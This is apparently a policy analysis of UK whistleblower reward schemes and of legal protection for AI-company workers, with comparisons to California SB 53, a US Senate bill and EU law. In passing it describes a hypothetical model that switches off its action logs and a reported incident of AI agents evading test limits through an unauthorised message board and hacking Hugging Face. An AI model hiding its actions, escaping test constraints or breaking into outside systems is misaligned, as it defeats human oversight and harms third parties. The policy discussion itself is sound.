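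People who took part in the crime pose a harder problem. The person who knows most about a bribery scheme may be the finance director who approved the payments. Prosecutors can already offer offenders immunity or a lighter sentence for helping. But Guildhall Chambers' *The price of justice* (2024) points out that prosecutors' guidance forbids any deal that lets an offender escape confiscation of the proceeds, because that would amount to paying for evidence. An SFO scheme that paid that finance director several million pounds would contradict this rule.

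In 2012 the US tax authority paid Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, $104 million for exposing how the bank helped Americans hide money, although he had been to prison for his own part in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), however, cannot pay anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case. A British scheme could reasonably exclude people who planned the crime and pay less to those who played a minor part. Excluding everyone involved would rule out many of the people with the best information.

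Ministers will also have to decide whether to reward people whose job is to detect wrongdoing. Bank staff, for example, must by law report suspected money laundering. Rewarding them for doing so would cost a great deal and might add few reports.

A worker would not lose PIDA's protection by claiming a reward. The rule against acting for personal gain does not apply to disclosures to prescribed persons, who include the SFO's director. The rule does apply to wider disclosures, but the 1996 Act disregards rewards payable under legislation.

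### Two new offences

Fisher wanted Parliament to create two offences alongside the scheme, one for knowingly making a false report under it and one for harassing or intimidating whistleblowers. Ministers are consulting on whether to create them. Fisher also recommended an independent panel to hear whistleblowers' appeals and complaints, according to the Law Gazette.

The first responds to the worry that money will attract liars. Pinsent Masons' *Review urges UK government to reform disclosure and fraud offences* quotes Melanie Ryan, a lawyer at the firm, who thinks it should go "some way" towards easing doubts about the quality of paid-for information. But it may add little to the law, because someone who invents a story for a reward probably already commits fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers dishonest false statements made for gain. An honest mistake would not be an offence under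 either law, but a company's lawyers could still mention the new one in a threatening letter. The scheme's guidance should therefore make the position of honest whistleblowers clear.

The harassment offence also overlaps with existing law. It is already a crime to intimidate someone who is helping a criminal investigation, or to harm them for it afterwards, including financially. Prosecutors do not seem to use this law against employers. A new offence would make more difference if Parliament said plainly whether it covers dismissal and demotion, the harms whistleblowers most often suffer.

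If the offence protected only people who report under the SFO scheme, it would not protect Ellen, because she reported to her own manager. False temperature records might be part of a fraud on the hospitals that buy the meals, but the SFO takes on only the largest cases and would not pursue one involving nine batches of chicken.

### The tax and competition schemes

Two British authorities already pay for information. One of them, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has done so for years at its own discretion and with little publicity. *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, puts HMRC's payments in the 2023 financial year at just £509,000.

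HMRC's Strengthened Reward Scheme, announced with the November 2025 Budget, is much more generous. According to Foot Anstey's *Whistleblowing and Tax Compliance*, a person whose information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million can receive between 15% and 30% of the tax recovered, with no upper limit. Penalties and interest don't count. The scheme targets large companies, wealthy individuals, and offshore and avoidance arrangements.

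WhistleblowersUK gives different terms, 10% to 30% of recoveries above £1 million. It is probably mistaken, because the National Whistleblower Center, an American group that campaigns for rewards, also gives the threshold as £1.5 million. Clifford Chance said the scheme launched in December 2025, but both campaign groups say it started in April 2026.

The National Whistleblower Center describes the payments as discretionary, so HMRC can refuse to pay for a tip that meets every condition. The center also noted that the official documents use the word "informant" and never "whistleblower".

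The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays for inside information about cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. The maximum payment is £250,000, according to WhistleblowersUK. People who took a leading part in a cartel have a different incentive to confess, because the CMA can grant them immunity from prosecution.

The SEC runs the best-known American scheme. It must pay eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected if the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to Mondaq's *Rewarding whistleblowers will only be effective as part of a wider package*.

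| Scheme | Subject | Minimum recovery | Payment | Guaranteed if the conditions are met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFO (proposed) | Economic crime | Undecided | Undecided; ministers are asking about a cap | Undecided |
| HMRC | Serious tax evasion and avoidance | £1.5 million in tax | 15–30% of the tax, with no cap | No |
| CMA | Cartels | None | Up to £250,000 | No |
| SEC | Breaches of US securities law | More than $1 million in sanctions | 10–30% of the sanctions, with no cap | Yes |

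### What a payment might be worth

Suppose Daniel, a payroll manager at a construction company, tells HMRC that the company has been paying hundreds of workers partly in cash to avoid tax. HMRC investigates and collects £2 million in tax, £700,000 in penalties and £200,000 in interest. Daniel's reward would be between 15% and 30% of the tax, or £300,000 to £600,000, because HMRC excludes penalties and interest from the calculation. If it included them, the same percentages would give him between £435,000 and £870,000.

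Daniel would have had no claim under this scheme if HMRC had collected only £1.4 million in tax. The smallest reward at £1.5 million is £225,000. A whistleblower near the threshold could therefore lose £225,000 because HMRC conceded £100,000 in a settlement he had no part in. Paying a percentage of only the amount above the threshold would avoid this jump, but rewards would be smaller in most cases.

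A cap would matter more in an SFO case. If a company paid a £40 million penalty for bribery, a reward of 10% to 30% would be £4 million to £12 million. Under a cap like the CMA's, the whistleblower would get £250,000, about 0.6% of the penalty. That might be a large sum to a junior bookkeeper, but a finance director could lose more in her first year out of work. Ontario's securities regulator takes a middle course, capping rewards at 5 million Canadian dollars.

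The government would also need to decide how to fund whistleblower rewards. HMRC can pay a whistleblower out of the tax they helped it collect. But criminal fines in Serious Fraud Office cases go to the Treasury, and the victims of a fraud have a strong claim to be compensated first. If a fraudulent company collapsed owing money to pensioners, an uncapped reward would be hard to defend.

### The evidence from America

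Nick Ephgrave, the SFO's director until earlier this year, did the most to put rewards on the government's agenda. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that in his first speech, in February 2024, he said about 700 UK whistleblowers had gone to US authorities since 2012. Fisher warned of "a drain of information" and said that 744 UK nationals gave tips to US programmes between 2012 and 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026).

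That is about 62 people a year. The SFO received 250 tips in 2023, so if all 62 had gone to the SFO instead, its total would have risen by about a quarter. But some of them presumably lived in America or were reporting American companies, and people can report to the authorities in both countries. The 744 are evidence that some British people will use a reward scheme, but we can't tell from them how many British crimes went undetected because people reported to America instead.

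Supporters also point out that the American programmes attract far more tips. WilmerHale contrasts the SFO's 250 with more than 26,000 at the SEC in the same year, though the SEC's own annual report gives about 18,000, still 70 times as many. But the SEC oversees the whole American securities market, so its nearest British equivalent is the FCA. The FCA has received about 1,000 to 1,150 whistleblowing reports a year in recent years. America has about five times Britain's population, so the SEC gets roughly three times as many tips per person as the FCA. Rewards may well explain much of the difference, but the SEC also has a higher profile and a longer record of imposing huge penalties.

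The growth in tips over time is better evidence. The SEC programme received about 3,000 tips in its first full year, and the number rose sixfold in just over a decade as news of the awards spread. It is less clear what share of the extra tips was useful.

Very few people who send a tip receive money, although those with good evidence have a much better chance. The law firm Ashurst, summarising research by the think tank RUSI, reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2011. The average award is about $5 million, but one person received $279 million, according to Freshfields, which is about an eighth of the total.

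The strongest argument for rewards is the amount of money recovered in the United States. Under the False Claims Act, an American law on fraud against the government, private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they win. In the year to September 2024, the US government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the Act, about $2.4 billion of it in cases that whistleblowers had started. Neither Fisher nor the UK government has proposed letting British whistleblowers bring such cases, so an SFO scheme would depend much more on what the agency did with its tips.

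That dependence could limit the benefits. The SFO can investigate only a small number of large cases at once, and each takes years. If rewards brought in ten times as many tips, it would need more staff to read them, and it would not pursue some good ones. The IRS, America's tax authority, paid whistleblowers $88.8 million in the year to September 2023, around 140 times what HMRC paid. HMRC's results should show fairly soon whether bigger rewards can close some of that gap. It would help if HMRC published how many tips were above the £1.5 million threshold and how many of those concerned tax it was not already pursuing, because paying 30% for information is a good bargain for the Treasury only if it produces revenue that inspectors were not about to find themselves.

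### Paid witnesses and juries

The SEC settles most of its cases and only has to meet the civil standard of proof, whereas the SFO often has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The defence would be entitled to know that a witness stood to gain from a conviction. Jo Mackie, a partner at the law firm Michelmores, told Ward-Brennan that the scheme is "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a whistleblower's financial motives.

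A common reply is that the SFO wants intelligence more than testimony. Mondaq's *Budget 2025 HMRC whistleblower scheme a welcome change* makes this point about rewards in general, while accepting that some whistleblowers may cooperate further. If a whistleblower tells investigators which server holds the false invoices, prosecutors can show the jury the invoices without calling the whistleblower to testify. Freshfields adds that the police and security services pay informants with far less unease.

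This reply works best for frauds that leave documents behind. In some cases the dispute is about what a director knew, and only a colleague who was in the room can say. The defence would ask her about the reward, and she would seem less credible if it depended on the verdict. The SFO could reduce this problem by fixing the reward before the trial and paying it whatever the jury decided. It would then sometimes pay for cases that failed, which seems acceptable.

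Fisher's report makes the problem a little harder to solve because he wants juries to go on trying serious fraud. The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill, however, would allow a judge alone to hear long and technical cases, according to the Law Gazette. A judge, like a jury, might discount a paid witness's evidence, but would have to give reasons.

The lawyers' views seem to differ with the kind of work they do. Mackie objects to the principle. Hodge (2026), in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, reports that white-collar crime lawyers regard the plans as significant and "inevitable". These lawyers may be right about the policy, but it would also bring them a good deal of work.

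### Whether people would bypass their employers

The other main objection is that employees would go straight to the authorities. Companies have invested in internal reporting partly because they can be prosecuted for failing to prevent bribery or fraud. Simmons & Simmons thinks a reward scheme would obviously make external reports more likely. Such a scheme could also undermine a duty on employers to investigate, since an employer can't investigate a concern that nobody has raised with it.

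American experience is fairly reassuring here. In its 2021 report, the SEC said that more than three-quarters of the insiders it had rewarded had first raised the matter inside the company or knew that managers were already aware of it. These are the few whose tips led to awards, and the others may have behaved differently. The SEC's rules also give people a reason to report internally first. Someone who reports to the company has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date, so a colleague can't get ahead of them by going to the SEC in the meantime.

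Britain could copy that rule cheaply. It should not make internal reporting compulsory, because an employee who reports a chief executive's bribery to the company may give him time to destroy the evidence.

The FCA used to share many of the critics' doubts. In 2014 it and the Bank of England's regulatory arm advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, saying there was no evidence that incentives produced more or better disclosures. The FCA's chief executive now says he is "not in principle opposed", according to Linklaters. WhistleblowersUK describes this as support, which overstates his position.

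### Rewards without protection

The commentary published by Mondaq argues that Britain has had the "worst of all worlds", with no rewards and only limited protection, and that payment should reflect what whistleblowers lose. This fairly describes Daniel's risk when he contacts HMRC. But a reward is a poor substitute for compensation because it depends on how much money the authorities recover, not on what happened to the whistleblower. A nurse who loses her career for reporting unsafe staffing would never qualify for a reward, and a banker could become rich from one without having suffered any retaliation.

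Ian Hargreaves of Quillon Law told Ward-Brennan that many people see whistleblowing as a public duty that nobody should profit from, and that the law against retaliation is less effective than it should be. Improving that law would help far more people than an SFO scheme, even if the scheme worked as well as its supporters hope.

WhistleblowersUK's bill for an Office of the Whistleblower contains no rewards for whistleblowers, and the group says it chose to leave them out. It wants the Office to calculate redress for retaliation in much the same way as damages for a personal injury. The group says whistleblowers speak up for justice, not money, and leaves it to Parliament to decide whether to introduce rewards.

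The proposal's future will depend heavily on the SFO's next director. Ephgrave made rewards a priority, and Pinsent Masons' *Whistleblower incentives scheme part of SFO business plan* reports that the agency's 2025–26 plan included making progress on them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* expect the proposal to influence whom the government appoints, because it would need the new director's full support.

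## The case for protecting AI workers in a UK frontier AI law

The public summary of the whistleblowing consultation does not mention AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, appeared on 18 November, five weeks after the consultation opened. It lists ten gaps in the UK's rules for "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and the tenth is "insufficient protection for whistleblowers".

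The committee worries most that the government depends on AI companies for its information. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and works with companies by agreement. The MPs point out that this arrangement does not guarantee AISI access to a model before its release or notice of an incident afterwards. If a company withholds a bad test result, the people who ran the test may be the only ones who can report it.

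About a page of the report covers whistleblowers. Most of the other gaps concern powers that would make the government less dependent on whistleblowers, such as a right to test models and mandatory incident reporting. The committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps and wants ministers to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

Some of the new duties would themselves extend whistleblower protection. PIDA already covers a worker who reports a breach of a legal obligation. If Parliament obliged developers to report serious incidents, an employee who revealed that her company had hidden one would have a straightforward case under PIDA. A clause written for AI workers therefore matters most if Parliament never creates the new duties, or for dangers they don't cover.

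### The hearing on 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry first heard from former employees of AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who both used to work at OpenAI (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that one former OpenAI researcher told the MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. The MPs then heard from representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by AISI's director and two senior officials.

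A current employee who gives evidence to a parliamentary committee has unusually strong protection. An Act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish somebody for giving such evidence, and parliamentary privilege stops an employer from suing over what a witness says there. But this helps only people whose evidence a committee decides to take, and few engineers with a worrying test result will be invited to give evidence.

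### An argument first made about American law

Much of the case for protecting AI workers comes from the United States. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses Kokotajlo as its main example. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

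*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, an American policy brief, says AI staff there must rely on a patchwork of state laws or try to present their concerns as matters for the financial regulator. It also cites anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation.

That fear has probably grown since. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three believe their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the firings as evidence against self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers for a living and is not neutral. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) makes the narrower point that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

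None of this shows that British law has the same fault. PIDA covers almost every industry, and it protects reports of danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. A clause like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign would be void in Britain insofar as it stopped him from making a protected disclosure. The British case for special protection for AI workers therefore has to rest on what PIDA does not cover.

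### Dangers that break no law

Suppose Ruth tests new models at the London office of an American AI developer. The company already uses one of them to write its software. In 3 of 60 test runs, that model switches off the logs that record its actions. Ruth emails her manager that the company should stop using the model until somebody can explain why it did this. He takes her off the testing team.

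She could easily have shown a danger to health or safety if the model had given working instructions for making a nerve agent. Her actual concern is harder to fit into that category, because missing logs do not injure anyone. She would have to explain that a model which hides its actions might sabotage the software it writes, that the company might use that software to build its next model, and that somebody could eventually be hurt. A tribunal might accept this, but the company's lawyers would question every step.

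She could also argue that her employer was breaching a legal obligation, but no British law requires a developer to test a model before using it internally. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, most of the leading companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models, but the promises are voluntary. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016) that conduct can be immoral, or contrary to guidance, without breaching a legal obligation. So a worker who reports only that her company has broken its Seoul promises, or its own published safety policy, probably has no protection. PIDA also counts breaches of foreign law, which helps where another country has made such promises binding.

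Ruth's best argument may be section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in a cooling tower. The prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had breathed in the bacteria, because a possible danger was enough. If the same reasoning applies to an AI developer, Ruth can argue that her employer is already breaking the law by running a model it does not understand.

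Prosecutors seem never to have used section 3 this way, but Ruth's protection does not depend on it. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the law could protect a lecturer for reporting what he reasonably believed to be a crime, even if it was not one. But Ruth must have held her belief when she wrote the email. Few engineers are thinking of the 1974 Act when they report a test result, and a tribunal may not accept a legal theory that her barrister thought of a year later.

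### Risks that may never happen

PIDA covers wrongdoing and danger that have already happened or are "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a consultant had warned that a company's planned redundancies could breach employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that "could" was not enough, because "likely" means more probable than not. Many people who worry about frontier AI think a catastrophe is possible but improbable. A worker who put the chance at 5% would fail that test.

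The health and safety category may protect Ruth because its wording requires that somebody's health or safety is likely to be "endangered", not that somebody is likely to be hurt. A bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing this year endangers everyone who drives over it today. On this reading, Ruth needs to believe that the danger is probably real, but not that the disaster will probably happen. This seems the better reading, and it is how most people would understand the word in a factory or a hospital. But there appears to be no decided case about AI, and the court said in *R v Porter* (2008) that a risk under the 1974 Act must be real and not hypothetical.

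An expert's belief must also be reasonable for an expert, and experts in this field disagree. Recent government warnings have made this test easier for workers to meet. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told the prime minister on 29 November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute also found no reliable proof that present safety methods would work on more powerful systems. An employer would now struggle to persuade a tribunal that no reasonable person could share Ruth's worry.

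However, the law would probably not have protected Ruth if she had sent her manager only that sentence from AISI's letter, because it describes what could happen and gives no facts about her own company. Her result of 3 runs out of 60 gives her a much stronger claim to protection. This distinction seems reasonable, since a company can investigate a test result but can do little with a general prediction.

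The table gives the probable position today for a worker who honestly and reasonably believes the report and thinks making it is in the public interest.

| What the worker reports | Would PIDA cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model gives working help with a nerve agent | Yes, as a danger to health or safety |
| The company trained a model in Britain on pirated books | Yes, as a breach of a legal obligation |
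| AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test | Probably, because the worker could reasonably think that somebody had committed a crime |
| A model in internal use sometimes switches off its logs | Uncertain; it depends on showing a danger to people |
| The company skipped a test that its own safety policy promised | Probably not, unless a contract or a law makes the policy binding |
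| The company is automating its research faster than staff can check it | Probably not, without more specific evidence of danger |

The present law covers much of what AI workers might report, including the most obviously dangerous findings. It is weaker on early warning signs and broken promises, even though a warning is most useful before anyone is in obvious danger. Parliament has dealt with similar uncertainty before, when it made sexual harassment a separate category of whistleblowing disclosure in the Employment Rights Act 2025.

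AI companies have a reasonable objection to going much further. Their staff hold strong and conflicting views about risk, and a category as broad as "any risk from advanced AI" might protect everyone who argued against a product launch. Companies must be able to reject an objection and carry on. PIDA would let them, because it only forbids punishing the person who objected. But as the *Kong* case showed, employers and workers often disagree about whether a dismissal was for the objection or for how the worker raised it.

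### Nobody obvious to tell

Ruth is fully protected for telling her employer if her email qualifies. If her manager ignores it, her next step is to go to a prescribed person, but no such body has an obvious responsibility for frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and says that no single body co-ordinates its regulation. When taking evidence from regulators, the committee heard that the Information Commissioner's Office can deal with harms involving personal data and that the communications regulator Ofcom covers only its own sector, so missing logs are not clearly a matter for either.

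Ruth could in principle report her finding to the Health and Safety Executive, which has the power to act on it. Its remit as a prescribed person includes dangers to the public from people's work, and its inspectors can order an employer to stop an activity that risks serious injury. But their expertise is in hazards such as scaffolding and chemical plants, so they would presumably have to ask AISI what the test result meant.

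Ruth would probably prefer to go to AISI directly, but it does not seem to be on the list of prescribed persons. To do so, she would have to meet PIDA's stricter conditions for wider disclosures, just as she would if she went to a newspaper. Disclosures to the outside experts that the dismissed OpenAI researchers wanted staff to be free to work with would face the same conditions. MPs are on the list, but only for subjects that another prescribed person already covers.

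Ministers could add AISI by order, without waiting for an AI bill. This looks like the easiest useful change for AI workers, since AISI has people who could judge Ruth's results in a day. However, AISI cannot compel companies to act, and it depends on their goodwill for access to their models. Companies might share less with AISI if it also took confidential reports from their staff, or they might equally share more if they expected it to hear about problems anyway. Nobody can know which without trying it, but the government relies wholly on what companies choose to tell it, so it has less to lose than it may think.

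Relying on existing regulators to oversee AI works badly for Ruth, because her company is using its model only to build other models, so the model has not reached any sector with its own regulator. The approach suits cases such as a bank's lending software, where a worried employee can go to the FCA. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, supported it in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the great majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Parallel Parliament also records that the Conservative peer Lord Harper told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply a set of principles to AI, and that he did not want a single AI regulator.

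### Who has proposed what

The business committee made the most prominent British call for protection aimed at AI workers in the tenth gap it identified. Most other proposals for AI legislation concern regulators and duties on companies, and would help whistleblowers indirectly.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a wide-ranging AI bill, and its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, asks for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, asked in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Either regulator would be a natural choice for a prescribed person, so Ruth would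 at last have a regulator to report to. But one whose main concern was discrimination or privacy might not know what to do with her logs.

The Conservative peer Lord Holmes wants a bill that applies to every sector. He has proposed "AI responsible officers" across business (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An engineer could sensibly approach such an officer first, but the officer would also work for the company, so Parliament would need to protect the officer from retaliation as well.

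A more modest proposal would help Ruth more. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the government should enforce the Seoul commitments by law, including testing before release. Skipping a test would then breach a legal obligation, and the fifth row of the table would change to "yes". The fourth row would also change if the rules covered models that a company used only internally, which is one of the committee's other gaps.

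The most far-reaching proposal is the campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and give the state powers to monitor developers. PIDA's existing legal obligation category would cover any worker who reported a breach of the ban.

The whistleblowing groups' general proposals would also apply to AI companies. Protect's wider definition of a worker would cover outside testers, who may know as much about a model's faults as the staff do. The 2022 bill for an Office of the Whistleblower, which WhistleblowersUK's draft closely follows, covers more subjects and is less strict about who can receive a disclosure. Ruth could surely take her finding to AISI under it.

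This raises the question of whether AI workers should have rights that nurses and accountants do not. A biologist who sees an early sign of danger in a laboratory that has broken no rule faces much the same difficulty as Ruth. Parliament could help both by amending the general list to cover a serious risk to the public, even if the harm is unlikely. That seems fairer than a clause for one industry, and a frontier AI law could then focus on creating duties and naming an expert body to receive reports. The argument for a separate clause is mainly about timing, since ministers might pass a frontier AI law before they finish reforming PIDA, though so far they have shown little sign of doing so.

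### From a promised law to four principles

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. No bill followed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one. Westminster Brief records an MP asking on 20 May whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

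An incident in July made the question more urgent. Several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In this letter to Narayan, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *The Guardian* reported later in September that the government's plans for an AI safety law had lapsed.

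Narayan, by then in the cabinet as AI minister, gave an unusual reason for not legislating. He told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may have to pay the owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime.

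Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not address models trained abroad and used in London, which is Ruth's situation. It also leaves an engineer in Britain with clearer protection if she reports that her company copied novels without permission than if she reports that its model is hiding what it does.

At the October hearing, officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The government's tone changed at the end of November, after AISI's letter. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, told senior MPs the next day that he was "drawing a line in the sand". Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript in which Burnham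 sets out four principles:

- people must keep control of AI at every level
- developers must be open about what they know and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks
- AI should be a force for good, with the most benefit and the least risk

Burnham wants these to start a conversation about global rules. He hopes to lead that conversation when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An international agreement could matter a great deal because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But nobody can bring a claim under a treaty in a British employment tribunal until Parliament legislates.

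The principles do not mention whistleblowers, though two of them depend on people being able to speak up. If a company hid an incident, its staff would be the most likely to reveal it. Burnham also suggested placing independent experts inside AI companies. An expert AISI sent to Ruth's office would be AISI's employee, so PIDA might not stop the company from having the expert removed for what she reported. Such a scheme would need its own whistleblower protection from the start.

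No frontier AI bill was before Parliament in early December. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its answer on the ten gaps is due by 18 January 2027, ten days after the whistleblowing consultation closes. The business department is responsible for whistleblowing law and shares responsibility for AI with the Cabinet Office, so ministers cannot justify treating the two separately on the grounds that different departments handle them.

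## What an AI-specific protection would have to say

If ministers put whistleblower protection into a frontier AI law, they can borrow from three foreign models. *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, is the only one that is both specific to AI companies and in force.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is still a proposal. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections and would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict,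 so its model may not last.

The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs a channel for such reports.

Two American guides go through the drafting choices. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) sets out the views of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI workers who raise concerns, and of the think tank CARMA. The Institute for Law & AI's older guide, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, discusses a draft of SB 53 that changed a good deal before it passed.

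### Which risks, and how certain

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the Act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. It also protects some employees who report a lawful danger, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to cause the harm in one of three ways:

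- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

An engineer can seldom say how many people a fault might kill. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person had told the model to carry out. (AIWI's Karl Koch helped write this analysis, so the two groups' agreement about SB 53 counts for less than it seems to.)

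PIDA has no such threshold, since a danger to one person's health is enough. For most dangers, a British clause copied from California would add little to existing law. Employers might argue that Parliament meant the stricter test to replace PIDA for AI companies. SB 53 avoids that argument by stating that it leaves California's general whistleblowing law intact, and a British clause would need a similar statement.

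The US bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers breaches of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to delete the words about failing to respond, because they would require a worker to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then point to any response, however cosmetic. They are right, because a whistleblower often knows about the danger but not what managers did about it.

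The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a worker can often describe a reckless release as a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. It protects reports of future breaches no more broadly than PIDA does, since those breaches must be "very likely".

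Neither American guide recommends California's threshold, although Ganz and Koch would accept its numbers as a fallback, without the list of ways in which the harm must come about. The Institute for Law & AI would protect anyone who believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific, whereas Ganz and Koch ask what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe. A good faith test would protect a tester who had ignored obvious evidence that he was wrong, so PIDA's reasonable belief test seems better, but its word "likely" should change. Parliament could protect information that tends to show a serious danger to the public, whether or not harm is likely.

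An AI-specific protection would need to cover broken safety promises separately. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the US bill should cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures, which SB 53 already makes unlawful for large developers. SB 53 may already help some workers in London, because PIDA covers disclosures about breaches of foreign law. An employee could argue that a developer covered by SB 53 had breached a legal obligation by skipping a test its framework required.

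### Contractors, outside testers and former staff

SB 53's protection for reporting lawful dangers covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean a few people on a safety team, or it might include everyone in information security. Contractors have no protection, though early drafts covered both them and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Institute's guide calls SB 53's coverage of contractors "close to ideal", but that assessment was of a draft.

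The US bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It does not cover the staff of outside evaluation organisations, who often test a model under an unpaid partnership with its developer. Gitau and colleagues would add anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This definition is useful because it depends on access rather than pay.

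The EU Directive covers self-employed people, subcontractors' staff, volunteers, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's report. PIDA covers former workers and most agency workers, but not the genuinely self-employed. An employee of an evaluation firm has rights against her own firm, but may have none against the developer whose model she tested.

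Retaliation against a testing firm is harder to prevent than retaliation against a person. The developer could decline to share its next model with the firm. Ganz and Koch would protect organisations as well as individuals, but while access is voluntary, a company can nearly always find another reason to refuse it.

### Who receives the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the whistleblower every month and tell their directors about the reports every quarter, with an exception for executives accused of wrongdoing. This goes further than Amendment 96, which would not have required British employers to tell a whistleblower anything.

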